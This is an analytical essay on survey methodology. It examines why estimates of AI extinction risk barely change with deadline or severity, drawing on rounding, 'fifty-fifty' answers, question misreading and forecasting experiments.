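Rounding is less able to explain equal answers for different dates. Suppose she rounds to the nearest 5% and thinks the yearly risk is constant from the start of 2027. The lowest belief she could round to 5% for 2050 is 2.5%, which implies just over 7.5% for 2100, and she would round that to 10%. So if she writes 5% for both dates, either she expects the yearly risk to decline or something other than this rounding is keeping her answers equal.

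The third row of the table shows the opposite problem. Her belief barely changes, but it crosses 7.5%, so her answer doubles. Giustinelli and colleagues call such errors "boundary mistakes". In their example, two people who round to the nearest 25 think their chances of living past 75 are 37% and 38%, so they answer 25% and 50%.

The fourth row is the exception to the limit. Unlike two answers of 5%, two answers of 0% can hide beliefs that differ by any ratio, as long as both are small enough to round to 0. For example, the tournament superforecasters' median estimates of AI extinction were 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. Someone who shared those estimates and rounded to whole percentages would answer 0% both times.

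### Medians that stick and jump

If nearly everyone gives round answers, the median will almost always be a round number. For example, it stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent is among those who answered 5%, then jumps to another answer.

The Expert Survey asked researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 42.2% gave less than 5% to "extremely bad" and 37.8% gave 10% or more. The remaining 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5%. The median falls in this group, and would leave it only if about 8% of all respondents dropped below 5% or about 12% rose to 10% or more.

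That leaves room for beliefs to change a lot. Suppose the researchers in the middle group all round to the nearest 5, and their beliefs are spread evenly from 2.5% to 7.5%. If every belief then fell by 40%, a third of the group would drop below 2.5% and write 0. The share answering below 5% would rise to about 49%, so the median would still be 5%.

A few changed answers can also move the median a lot. The question about "human inability to control" AI had a median of 10%, double that of the other two extinction questions. Of the 661 people who answered it, 51.4%, or about 340, gave 10% or more. If ten of them had written 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. Medians of 5%, 5% and 10% are therefore weak evidence both that the first two groups agreed and that the third group's estimates were twice as high.

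The share of respondents at or above a threshold is more informative here than the median. On one of the two questions with a median of 5%, 41.2% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with 51.4% on the question with a median of 10%. That gap is about four times the typical sampling error, so the wording almost certainly made a difference. Saying that the share giving at least 10% was ten percentage points higher sounds much less dramatic than saying that the estimate doubled, but it describes the result better.

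### What the rest of the distribution shows

A median can stay the same while opinion changes. The median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was the same in all three waves of the survey, but the share of respondents who gave such outcomes a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows this change by charting every machine-learning researcher's answer in order.

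Opinion then moved the other way between 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. In 2022, the median would have doubled if another 2% or so of respondents had answered 10% or more. In 2023, it would have taken another 12%. The published median was 5% in both years, although the middle researcher's position had shifted down through most of the group that answered 5%.

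Rounding distorts means less, because the errors mostly cancel out. Suppose 100 people round to the nearest 5, their beliefs are spread evenly, and each lowers her belief by one percentage point. About 20 will cross a boundary and lower their answers by five points, so the mean answer also falls by one point. But a mean is sensitive to careless answers and to a few very high ones. Researchers who want to show whether severity or the time horizon matters should publish either the mean and the shares of answers above several thresholds, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, or the whole distribution.

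Rounding doesn't seem to be hiding a large overall effect of the Expert Survey's 100-year limit. If the limit had lowered everyone's beliefs by 40%, rounding might have kept the median at 5%, but the mean would have fallen from 16.2% to below 10%. The mean with the limit was 14.4%, which is too far above 10% for sampling error to explain.

However, cutting an answer from 1% to 0.1% hardly affects the mean, so the means are little help in judging whether low estimates changed. There is slight evidence that they may have. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles (the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list) was 19 percentage points without the limit and 19.9 points with it. Quartiles of 1% and 20% would produce the first gap, and quartiles of 0.1% and 20% the second. If those values are right, the lower quartile was a tenth as large with the limit, while the median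 and the upper quartile were the same. But quartiles jump between popular answers just as medians do, so a small number of people could have caused this.

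## Does an answer of 50% mean "I don't know"?

Quite often it does. In two American surveys about the stock market, roughly three in five people who answered 50% either admitted to being unsure or had just given an answer that ruled it out. Someone who uses 50% this way will probably give it for both 2050 and 2100, and for both the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone, so her answers won't change with time horizon or severity. But answers of 50% can't explain a median of 5%, and the published surveys of AI risk give little indication of how many such people took part.

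### A phrase that becomes a number

Most people are unlikely to die of breast cancer, so estimates of that risk should become rare well below 50%. However, in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) noticed a "blip" at exactly 50 in several surveys of this kind. Rounding can't explain it, since people don't round 3% to 50%. In two studies, the blip disappeared when people were given a scale with explicit options instead of a blank to fill in. The researchers concluded that a blank leads some people to think in words, and "fifty-fifty" is a common way of saying that one has no idea.

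In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) studied who answers 50% and when, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. Children, less educated adults and less numerate people gave this answer more often. People also gave it more often for events they felt they had little control over. They gave it less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer something than when asked about the risk to one individual, perhaps because the first question sounds like a request for a count.

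That wording is hard to use in questions about human extinction. There is only one humanity, and it either dies out or doesn't, so these questions resemble the kind that gets more answers of 50%.

Researchers who had already collected answers in fill-in blanks needed a way to correct them. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, proposed two procedures. Each estimates how many people would have answered 50 on a visible numeric scale, treats the remaining 50s as excess, and moves the excess to other numbers. The researchers checked the procedures on their own earlier data and then applied them to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution, so they evidently thought experts' answers might need correcting too.

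Suppose 100 people estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Twenty answer 50% and the other 80 average 10%, so the mean is 18%. If only five people would have answered 50% with a visible scale, the other 15 answers of 50% are excess. The simplest correction redistributes those 15 in the same proportions as the other 80 answers, which lowers the mean to 12%.

This correction may improve an estimate for the group, but nobody can tell which five of the twenty meant 50%. It therefore doesn't help us decide whether a woman who wrote 50% twice was expressing a belief. It also assigns other people's opinions to those who had none.

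### Asking people what they meant

In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked people directly. They had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely to say they didn't know than people who gave any other answer. Less educated and less numerate people gave 50% as their answer more often, apparently because they more often didn't know the chances.

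The study also gives some reason to believe these explanations. A person's real chance of surviving a decade depends on age and health, and the probabilities that people called good estimates tracked their age, illnesses and visits to specialists more closely than the ones they labelled "don't know".

If a blank answer space prompts people to write "fifty-fifty", a better format should reduce the problem. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, tested this in an online survey of a nationally representative Dutch sample. People estimated their chances of dying, catching flu and having other health problems, using one of three randomly assigned formats: a blank, a line running from 0% to 100%, or the same line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked on it. Both lines reduced the use of 50%, 0% and 100%, especially among less numerate people.

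Accuracy improved less than the drop in answers of 50% might suggest. Answers in all three formats were related to people's health and behaviour, and where the formats differed, the lines did only slightly better. Someone who has no idea what the chances are still has to click somewhere on the line, and she may click on the same place for 2050 and 2100. Her answers would then be the same for both years, just not 50%.

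A visible scale doesn't always remove the blip, either. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, in other versions, die). The forecast described this as "likely" or "unlikely", gave a range (60–90% or 10–40%), or did both. Everyone then used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the probability the analyst had in mind.

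An answer of 50% falls outside both ranges, so it was wrong in every version. People who saw only words were more likely to give that answer than those who saw numbers. The word "half" in the scenario may have suggested 50 to some of them, but it appeared in every version. The result suggests that people fall back on 50 partly because they have no numbers to work from, and most people asked about human extinction have none.

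### Why not delete the 50s?

In 2008 the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50, asked for the chance that shares in a mutual fund would rise over the next year. Anyone who answered 50% was then asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were unsure of the chances. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, reports that 62% of the people who had answered 50% (2,124 of 3,399) chose "unsure". Researchers using the data then dropped these people from their analysis.

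People could also answer "don't know" to the original question, and 2,998 did. Counting both groups, about 5,100 people said at one point or the other that they didn't know, and two-fifths of them had first answered 50%. So even when people can decline to answer, some who don't know still give a number. But only people who had said 50% were asked the follow-up, so we can't tell from it how many of those who said 20% or 70% were just as unsure.

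Gouret found a way to check the other answers too. He used telephone interviews from 1999 to 2001 in which people imagined putting $1,000 into a mutual fund and named the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later. The interviewer then asked for the chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts. Someone who had named $600 and $1,100 would first be asked about $500. She had said the fund would not fall below $600, so she should answer close to 100%. Because people may use "lowest" and "highest" loosely, Gouret accepts any answer of 90% or more as a sensible prediction. An answer of 50% is at least 40 points too low, and he classes it as uninformative.

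Of the 236 people who answered 50% to the first of the four questions, 150 (64%) had contradicted themselves in this way. The other 86 were asked about an amount inside their own range, so 50% could be what they believed. Deleting every 50% answer would discard those 86 as well.

It would also leave a lot of noise. Gouret found another 90 uninformative answers that were not 50s, mostly multiples of ten and numbers ending in 5. He concludes that 50s make up at most 70% of the uninformative answers he identified. The share was between 60% and 65% in each of the three waves, though it reached 74% in a smaller sample of people whose answers were complete and varied enough for further analysis. The true share could be higher, because his method can't classify answers about amounts inside a person's own range, which made up more than a quarter of the answers.

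The remaining noise obscured the link between perceived risk and expected returns. In the first wave, among people whose answers fitted together well, those who thought the fund riskier also expected it to earn more, and differences in perceived risk accounted for 82% of the variation in expected returns. Among everyone whose answers Gouret could classify, the figure was only 11%. It rose to 43% when he excluded the uninformative 50s, and to more than 60% when he also excluded the other uninformative answers.

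Someone who gives an uninformative 50 may have tried and found that she had no idea, or may not have tried. Gouret acknowledges that people also contradict themselves because they don't want to make the effort. The follow-up question in the 2008 survey is better evidence of ignorance, since people chose the word "unsure" themselves.

### How "don't know" becomes a flat answer

Someone who has no idea whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 usually has no idea about 2100 either. She may write 50% for both without meaning to rule out a first catastrophe between the two dates. She may also write 50% both for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and for one that kills everyone.

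Asking for the probability of survival as well as extinction exposes a careless respondent who writes 5% every time, but not one who writes 50% to mean "I don't know". Her two answers add up to 100% and look consistent. A question with three possible answers would be more revealing. Suppose she has to divide 100% among extinction by 2050, extinction between 2050 and 2100, and no extinction by 2100. "Fifty-fifty" no longer fits, so she might put a third in each. That would give extinction a 33% chance by 2050 and a 67% chance by 2100, and she would look very sensitive to the date even though she still doesn't know.

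In Gouret's data, 120 (11%) of the 1,125 people who answered all four questions about the fund gave the same probability each time. Giving the same probability for $500, $900, $1,000 and $1,100 implies that the fund has no chance of ending up between $500 and $1,100. These people could have repeated any number, not only 50, and some may just have wanted to end the call. But they ignored differences between the questions, much like people who give the same probability whether a question about AI concerns a tenth of humanity or everyone.

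Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" can make a group look either more or less sensitive to the time horizon than it is. A person may feel sure that nothing terrible will happen by 2050 but have no idea about 2100, so she answers 2% for the first date and 50% for the second. Her second answer is 25 times her first, although she has formed no belief about the later date.

### Looking for a spike in AI surveys

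If many people answer "fifty-fifty" to questions about AI catastrophe, the mean will be too high and a low median will barely change. Random answers would have the same effect, but they would be scattered across the scale, whereas fifty-fifty answers should produce a spike at 50, with far fewer answers at 40 and 60.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers to write in a number for extinction, the format most prone to this problem. The mean for its general question was 16.2% and the median 5%. A spike at 50% would fit these figures, but so would many other patterns. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the lower and upper quartiles were 19 points apart, which limits how large the spike could be. The lower quartile can't be above the median of 5%, so the upper quartile can't be above 24%, and at most a quarter of the researchers gave 50% or more. The same reasoning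 gives the same limit for the other two extinction questions.

A quarter of the researchers could still account for most of the mean. Suppose the lower half averaged 2% and the next quarter averaged 11%. To produce the mean, the top quarter must have averaged about 50%. If everyone in that top quarter had answered 50%, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers were spread) would have been about 20 points, but it was 23. So at least some of them gave answers well away from 50%, such as 25% or 90%.

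High answers seem to have been rarer when the format left less room for "fifty-fifty". When researchers had to divide 100% among five possibilities, only one in ten gave 25% or more to "extremely bad" outcomes. We would expect this if some of the high answers about extinction really meant "don't know", but dividing up 100% could also have lowered sincere estimates.

Respondents with no opinion could choose the middle option on the survey's verbal scales. AI Impacts asked some researchers whether an argument that AI would rapidly speed up technological progress was broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance", defined as 41–60%, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Many of these researchers may have thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong, but others may have had no view. We can't tell the two groups apart from the published medians.

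In the Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, one option was "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)", and the median answer before the event fell there. But the reported percentages imply only that at least seven of the 89 people chose it. Just 17% of the audience said they were very or completely confident in their answers, so many were unsure.

After the event, the median moved up to the 60–80% option, and the percentages imply that at most 13 people chose the coin-flip option. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and this group's confidence increased the most. Their first answers may have meant "don't know" until they formed an opinion. But they had just listened to the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and may simply have found him persuasive.

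In the Rethink Priorities poll of the American public on extinction by 2100, any spike at 50% was smaller than the cluster of answers around 1%. Answers of 50%, like random answers, may have raised the poll's mean, but they probably aren't the main reason it was so high.

Use of 50% to mean "I don't know" can't explain why the median was 5% both with and without a 100-year limit. Excluding the people who wrote 50% could only lower those medians or leave them unchanged. The medians must be equal because of people who answered at or near 5%.

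Answers of 50% could still hide part of the limit's effect on the mean answers, as random answers could. Counting the 50% answers in AI Impacts' released data would show how large that part might be.

Some people who answered 5% may still not have known the probability. Gouret shows that people with nothing to report also use numbers other than 50. But the phrase "fifty-fifty" doesn't explain why they would choose 5, so there must be another reason, such as 5% looking like a safe answer.

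### Ignorance mixed with unease

The "don't know" explanation may not be fully separate from worry. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that people answered 50% more often for events they felt less able to control, and few people feel able to control what AI companies build. If feeling helpless leads someone to answer 50%, the answer partly expresses a feeling.

However, people can feel powerless over something without fearing it, as with a coin toss. They also have less reason to learn the odds of something they can't influence, so they may answer 50% more often about events beyond their control because they know less about them. The 2,124 people who were "unsure" about a mutual fund show that answers of 50% can be common without anything like the dread of extinction, though some of them may have been anxious about their savings.

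The link with control might help explain why the Expert Survey's question about human inability to control AI had a higher mean than its broader general question. If the wording led seven in a hundred researchers to write 50% instead of about 3%, that alone would have raised the mean by 3.3 points, roughly the difference observed. This is a conjecture, and reading the word "control" in a question is different from feeling that one lacks it. If the conjecture is right, the released answers should include noticeably more 50s for this question than for the general one.

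The distinction matters most when someone uses the numbers to measure worry. A person who writes 50% for every severity and every date may be quite calm and have hardly thought about AI, yet she would look ten times as worried as someone who writes 5% throughout.

A survey could test this by asking everyone, whatever probability they gave, whether their answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know, and then asking separately how worried they were. If people who say they don't know answer 50% equally often whether or not they are worried, those answers express ignorance. If the worried ones answer 50% much more often, unease is probably part of the reason. The survey would need to put these questions to everyone because the comparison includes people who didn't know but gave a number other than 50%.

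## Do respondents answer the question that was written?

Respondents don't always answer the question that was written, and they seem to misread the event more often than the number. A respondent can overlook the deadline, treat a lesser and a greater disaster as the same thing, add or drop a condition, or use the percentage to say what she thinks of AI. Any of these can keep her answers from changing much with severity or time horizon, even if she is careful, good with numbers and not especially worried. Misreading can also explain why groups given different wordings produce similar answers, because people who overlook the only words that differ are in effect answering the same question. But some of the AI researchers in the Expert Survey seem to have noticed the deadline.

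### What a 30% chance of rain is a chance of

Some of the clearest evidence comes from weather forecasts, because people see them constantly and researchers know what the forecasters meant. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1980), Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, what a 30% probability of rain meant. American forecasters mean the chance of measurable rain at any given point in the forecast area. In the study, 39% chose that meaning, while 56% thought it was the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

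Respondents did much better on the number itself, with 65% and 90% choosing the right answer on two questions about what the probability meant. Removing the percentage didn't help, since only 28% correctly interpreted a forecast that rain was "likely".

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast means. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose "on 30% of the days like tomorrow", which is close to what forecasters intend. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time tomorrow. Several people thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

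Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the misunderstanding to the forecast, which omits what the 30% is a percentage of, so people decide for themselves. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

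People correct such mistakes only slowly with experience. Those who had lived with percentage forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the "days" meaning (a correlation of 0.2). Misreading a forecast may matter too little for people to correct it, since they would take an umbrella at about the same probability, between 51% and 56% on average, whichever meaning they chose. Someone who misreads a question about human extinction is even less likely to find out.

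In an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 63% chose the meaning of an 80% rain forecast that YouGov counted as right, though only 41% of those under 30 did. That meaning was an 80% probability of rain "tomorrow in your area", which is hard to tell apart from the reading that Murphy and colleagues counted as wrong, so the poll doesn't show that understanding has improved since 1980.

People fill gaps like these in every conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to be relevant and to tell them as much as they need to know, and that they use this expectation to work out what the speaker leaves unsaid. If a host asks "Have you eaten?", the guest assumes he means recently. Respondents interpret survey questions in much the same way, but they can't check whether they guessed right.

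### Overlooking the date

In the Expert Survey's 100-year question, the time limit comes in the last five words, after 22 others that include "human extinction". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* prints the words that differ between the three versions in bold, which makes the change obvious to readers of the paper. A respondent saw one sentence with no bold.

Respondents may also make the opposite mistake and assume a deadline when the question gives none. Few people who are asked whether AI will cause human extinction, with no date given, are likely to think thousands of years ahead. If most of them think only about the next century or so, they are in effect answering the 100-year question, and their answers should be similar to those of the group that was asked it. We can't tell from the medians whether one group overlooked the deadline or the other assumed one.

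Some researchers had trouble with dates elsewhere in the survey. AI Impacts asked for three pairs of dates and probabilities for milestones in AI progress, and 196 people (7% of respondents) gave at least one set in which the probability fell over time, which breaks the extension rule. Seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if they had to divide it among three separate periods. Others wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of the number of years requested.

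AI Impacts treated probabilities that fell at later dates as errors and removed them. This check would not have caught a respondent who ignored the dates and wrote 20% three times, because her probabilities did not fall.

People also misread time periods when an expert supplies the probability. *A tale of two cities* (McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai, 2015) describes earlier research in which people who were told the chance of a volcanic eruption within a certain period judged the risk to be higher later in that period. *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes* (Doyle, McClure and colleagues, 2020) reports that people tend to place the risk towards the end of the period and discount the danger today.

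A respondent who does this with AI might picture the disaster happening just before whichever deadline she reads. She would then be judging the same scene in 2050 and in 2100, and might well find it equally likely. This is a guess, because these studies gave people a probability, while AI surveys ask people to give one. But forecasters are also known to neglect deadlines in questions about geopolitics.

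The best evidence that some AI researchers noticed the 100-year limit is that fewer gave high answers when the question included it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 47% of those whose question had no limit gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41% of those whose question had the limit. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only one or two surveys out of a hundred. The limit therefore probably lowered some people's answers, although the median was 5% both times. Nobody knows how many others missed the limit, because nobody knows how far the share of high answers would have fallen if everyone had noticed it.

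AI researchers' answers can also change a great deal when the question is mainly about the date. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked them about the chance of an AI system having subjective experience, meaning an inner life of its own. The median answers were 1% that such a system already existed in 2024, 25% that one would exist by 2034, and 70% that one would exist by 2100.

### Different disasters under one name

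All three of the Expert Survey's extinction questions cover either extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Katja Grace explains that the wording is broad because the survey is about anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. She concedes that this leaves it unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

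Grace suspects that extinction's share is low. AI Impacts noticed that a number of respondents' written comments mentioned outcomes from the "similarly bad or disempowering" category. Grace adds that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other dangers than about extinction, though she calls this anecdotal. The comments show that some respondents were not thinking of extinction, but they are weak evidence of how common each reading was, because only a random subset of respondents got the open questions and Grace gives no count.

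This matters when another survey names only one of the two outcomes. Suppose a researcher gives a 1% chance to extinction and a 4% chance to people surviving without any power over their future. She correctly answers 5% to the AI Impacts question. If a pollster later asks her about extinction alone, she should say 1%. But if she remembers both questions as being about AI ending badly for humanity, she will say 5% again. Her two answers would be the same even though she has different beliefs about the two outcomes.

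Grace also suggests that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. Respondents might think of an engineered virus when they read the first word, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines when they read the second. Two people who both answer 5% may therefore be judging different scenarios.

Professional writers simplify the phrase as well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Yet it describes the Expert Survey's mean of 14.4% as only an extinction risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mentions headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. If people writing about the survey leave out disempowerment, respondents hurrying through it could easily do the same.

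Polls about jobs might seem to show that people do notice severity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares four of them and suggests that more extreme scenarios got lower numbers:

| Poll | Outcome named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | A reduction in the total number of jobs | 75% expected it |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Mass unemployment | 68% considered it an important concern |
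| YouGov | Replacement of jobs | 50% considered it an important concern |
| Expert Survey | Near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless | 47% considered it an important concern |

The mildest outcome did get the highest figure and the most extreme one the lowest. But "mass unemployment" sounds worse than "replacement of jobs" and still got a higher figure. The polls also questioned different groups of people, and Gallup asked its respondents what they expected, not what concerned them. These results provide very little evidence about whether an individual would lower her estimate for a worse outcome.

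### Adding or dropping an "if"

A respondent may also answer as though the question began "If such AI is built". Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity will exist by 2050, and an 80% chance that it will exist by 2100. She gives it a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would happen either at once or never. Her beliefs then imply:

P(catastrophe by 2050) = 0.2 × 10% = 2%

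P(catastrophe by 2100) = 0.8 × 10% = 8%

If she reads both questions as asking how dangerous such an AI would be, she answers 10% each time. In her view, the date affects only whether the AI will exist, and the added "if" makes the question conditional on its existence.

This mistake is easy to make in the Expert Survey. Its question about long-run impacts assumes that machines able to outdo people at every task will exist, but the later extinction questions do not include that assumption. Some respondents may have applied it to the extinction questions anyway, and others may never have accepted it.

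Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that not every AI researcher assumes such machines will be built. A researcher who shares his doubts but answers anyway must either imagine a world she doesn't expect or ignore the instruction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the scenarios didn't specify what the AI could do, when it could do it, or how it would cause extinction. Respondents have to fill in these details themselves, and they may imagine the same scenario for every question.

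A condition in the question can also make surveys hard to compare. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience of March 2026 was told to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The Expert Survey's question has no such condition. The organisers list this assumption and the seven answer ranges among the likely reasons the audience's median, in the 40–60% range, was so far above the AI researchers' 5%.

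The assumption can't explain the whole difference. A person's overall probability of catastrophe must be at least her probability that the companies go unimpeded multiplied by her probability of catastrophe if they do. So someone who would say 50% with the assumption and 5% without it must think there is at most a 10% chance that the companies will go unimpeded, and few people are that confident that regulators will step in.

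The ranges may have mattered more, because each came with a description, such as "unlikely" for 5–20% and "possible but unlikely" for 20–40%. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but unlikely might write 5% in a blank. At Harvard she might have chosen 20–40% because its description matched her view, and the organisers would have counted her answer as 30% when they calculated the mean. The same description might also seem right to her whether the question was about 2050 or 2100, or about a tenth of humanity or everyone.

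### A chance to say something else

People sometimes understand a question but use their answer to make a different point. The marketing researchers Gal and Rucker call this "response substitution", according to Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions*. In their example, a customer annoyed by a restaurant's service is asked about the food and uses her answer to express her dislike of the restaurant.

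Pollsters asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether the allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely", and among evangelical Christians that answer was more common than "less likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), who discuss this poll, argue that such questions exaggerate how much people's attitudes change, partly because respondents use them to show how much they support the candidate. Moore's supporters could have chosen "no difference", but that may have sounded lukewarm.

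People can also use a survey on AI risk to express a general opinion. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may write 30% for every disaster, and someone tired of hype may write 1%. Neither opinion depends on the deadline or the death toll, so the answers will barely change with either. This resembles the worry explanation, but the opinion need not involve fear. An illustrator who is angry that AI companies copied her work could give a high probability of extinction without worrying about it.

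In the Expert Survey, 671 people answered a question about public concern over future AI risks, and 55% of them said this concern was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Dietterich thought the survey focused on how much people should worry, at the expense of careful risk analysis. Respondents who saw it that way might have answered the extinction question as if it asked whether people should worry.

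However, answers to the question about long-run impacts do not look like votes. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, and among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave "extremely good" at least 5%. People who only wanted to declare themselves for or against AI would have had little reason to do this. But this question had five boxes in a row, which may encourage people to spread their answers, while the extinction question had only one.

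### Seventy years between two wordings

The survey's forecasts were 2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating every occupation, which shows how much wording can matter. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. The gap was more than 60 years in all three waves, including 104 years in 2022.

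*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible reasons why people answered the questions about tasks and occupations differently. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations, unlike the one about tasks, came after a series of questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. Based on its experience testing questions, AI Impacts suggests that people may also have thought about when machines would actually replace workers, even though the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

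Another result suggests that the question about occupations is the outlier. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own areas had progressed towards human-level performance since they began working in them. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, compared with 24 years in the forecast for tasks and 93 in the forecast for occupations.

If researchers can miss an instruction not to think about adoption, they can also miss "within the next 100 years". However, the size of the gap shows that they do respond to wording.

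Grace can reply that AI Impacts checked how people understood its questions. Test respondents took the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were choosing an answer. AI Impacts introduced the 100-year limit in 2023, and that year's new questions went through several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others.

Think-aloud interviews are a good way to find misreadings. A tester might say "I suppose you mean this century", or talk about extinction and never mention disempowerment. The interviews are much less useful for measuring how common a misreading is, because a handful of them can't distinguish a mistake that 5% of people make from one that 30% make. Testers may also read more carefully than usual because somebody is listening. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year so that it can compare the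 results. Even if testing exposes a problem with an old question, rewording it would make the results harder to compare with earlier years.

### Showing people the other version

Respondents who see only one version of the question have no cue that the deadline is important. Showing them both versions would make the deadline hard to miss, but it would also hint that their answers should change, because people asked nearly the same question twice usually assume the asker wants something new the second time.

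A less suggestive method is to show each person one version and then ask, without letting them look back, what deadline it gave and what outcome they had in mind. If answers are lower for 2050 than for 2100 only among people who remember the deadline, that would suggest that overlooked dates cause much of the flatness, though people who remember the deadline may also be more careful in other ways. If answers are just as flat among people who remember the deadline, overlooking it can't be the main reason.

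## Are answers as flat on subjects that frighten nobody?

Some answers on calm subjects are even flatter. In one experiment, ordinary forecasters gave the Syrian government almost the same chance of falling within three months as within six. People also respond too weakly to changed facts when they judge draws of coloured balls, share prices and the proportion of Americans who own a washing machine. This is probably because people who are unsure pull their estimates towards a middling value, whether or not they are afraid. But on calm subjects, as with AI, answers seem more often to change too little than not to change at all.

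### Three months or six

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test of whether forecasters notice deadlines. The superforecasters came from tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* explains that the organisers picked the top performers each year and put them in elite teams.

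The questions were about the Syrian uprising as it stood in early 2012. Researchers asked one random group how likely Bashar al-Assad's government was to fall in the next three months, and another group how likely it was to fall in the next six. They did this separately with superforecasters and regular forecasters.

| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month figure if the risk were constant |
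|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

Nobody had to believe that the risk was constant, since a rebellion can succeed early or fade. But if one person held the regular forecasters' two beliefs, she would think that Assad had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months and, if he survived those, less than a 2% chance in the next three. The superforecasters' answers imply a drop from 15% to about 11%, which is easy to defend. (Assad held on until December 2024.)

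Kahneman had predicted that the deadline would make no difference, because he expected forecasters to replace the hard question, how likely Assad was to fall within a given period, with an easier one about which side had the better arguments. Assad had well-armed supporters and powerful allies in the region, but soldiers were deserting in large numbers and the fighting had reached the capital. A forecaster who finds the two sides about equally strong says 50%, or 40% if Assad's side seems a little stronger. This reasoning doesn't involve the period, so the forecaster would give the same 40% for the next twenty-four hours.

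This is attribute substitution, as in Kahneman's account of the drowning birds, but people substitute a weighing of arguments rather than a feeling. A calm person could do the same with AI. She might think that machines cleverer than people would be hard to control, but that companies have strong reasons to keep control and that earlier prophecies of doom have failed. If the reassuring arguments seem much stronger, she writes 5%. Her arguments are the same for 2050 and 2100, and mostly the same whether the question is about a tenth of humanity dying or everyone dying, so she writes 5% each time.

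The superforecasters avoided flat answers by taking the deadline into account, even though no one saw both versions of the question, so nothing hinted that the answer should depend on it. The regular forecasters judged the same event, so the subject alone can't have made their answers flat.

The Syrian question is an extreme case, though. In other tests by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, regular forecasters' answers changed with the scope of the question, but by less than they should have. The near-identical 40% and 41% may be partly due to chance, or to something peculiar to Syria.

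### Adding up the years

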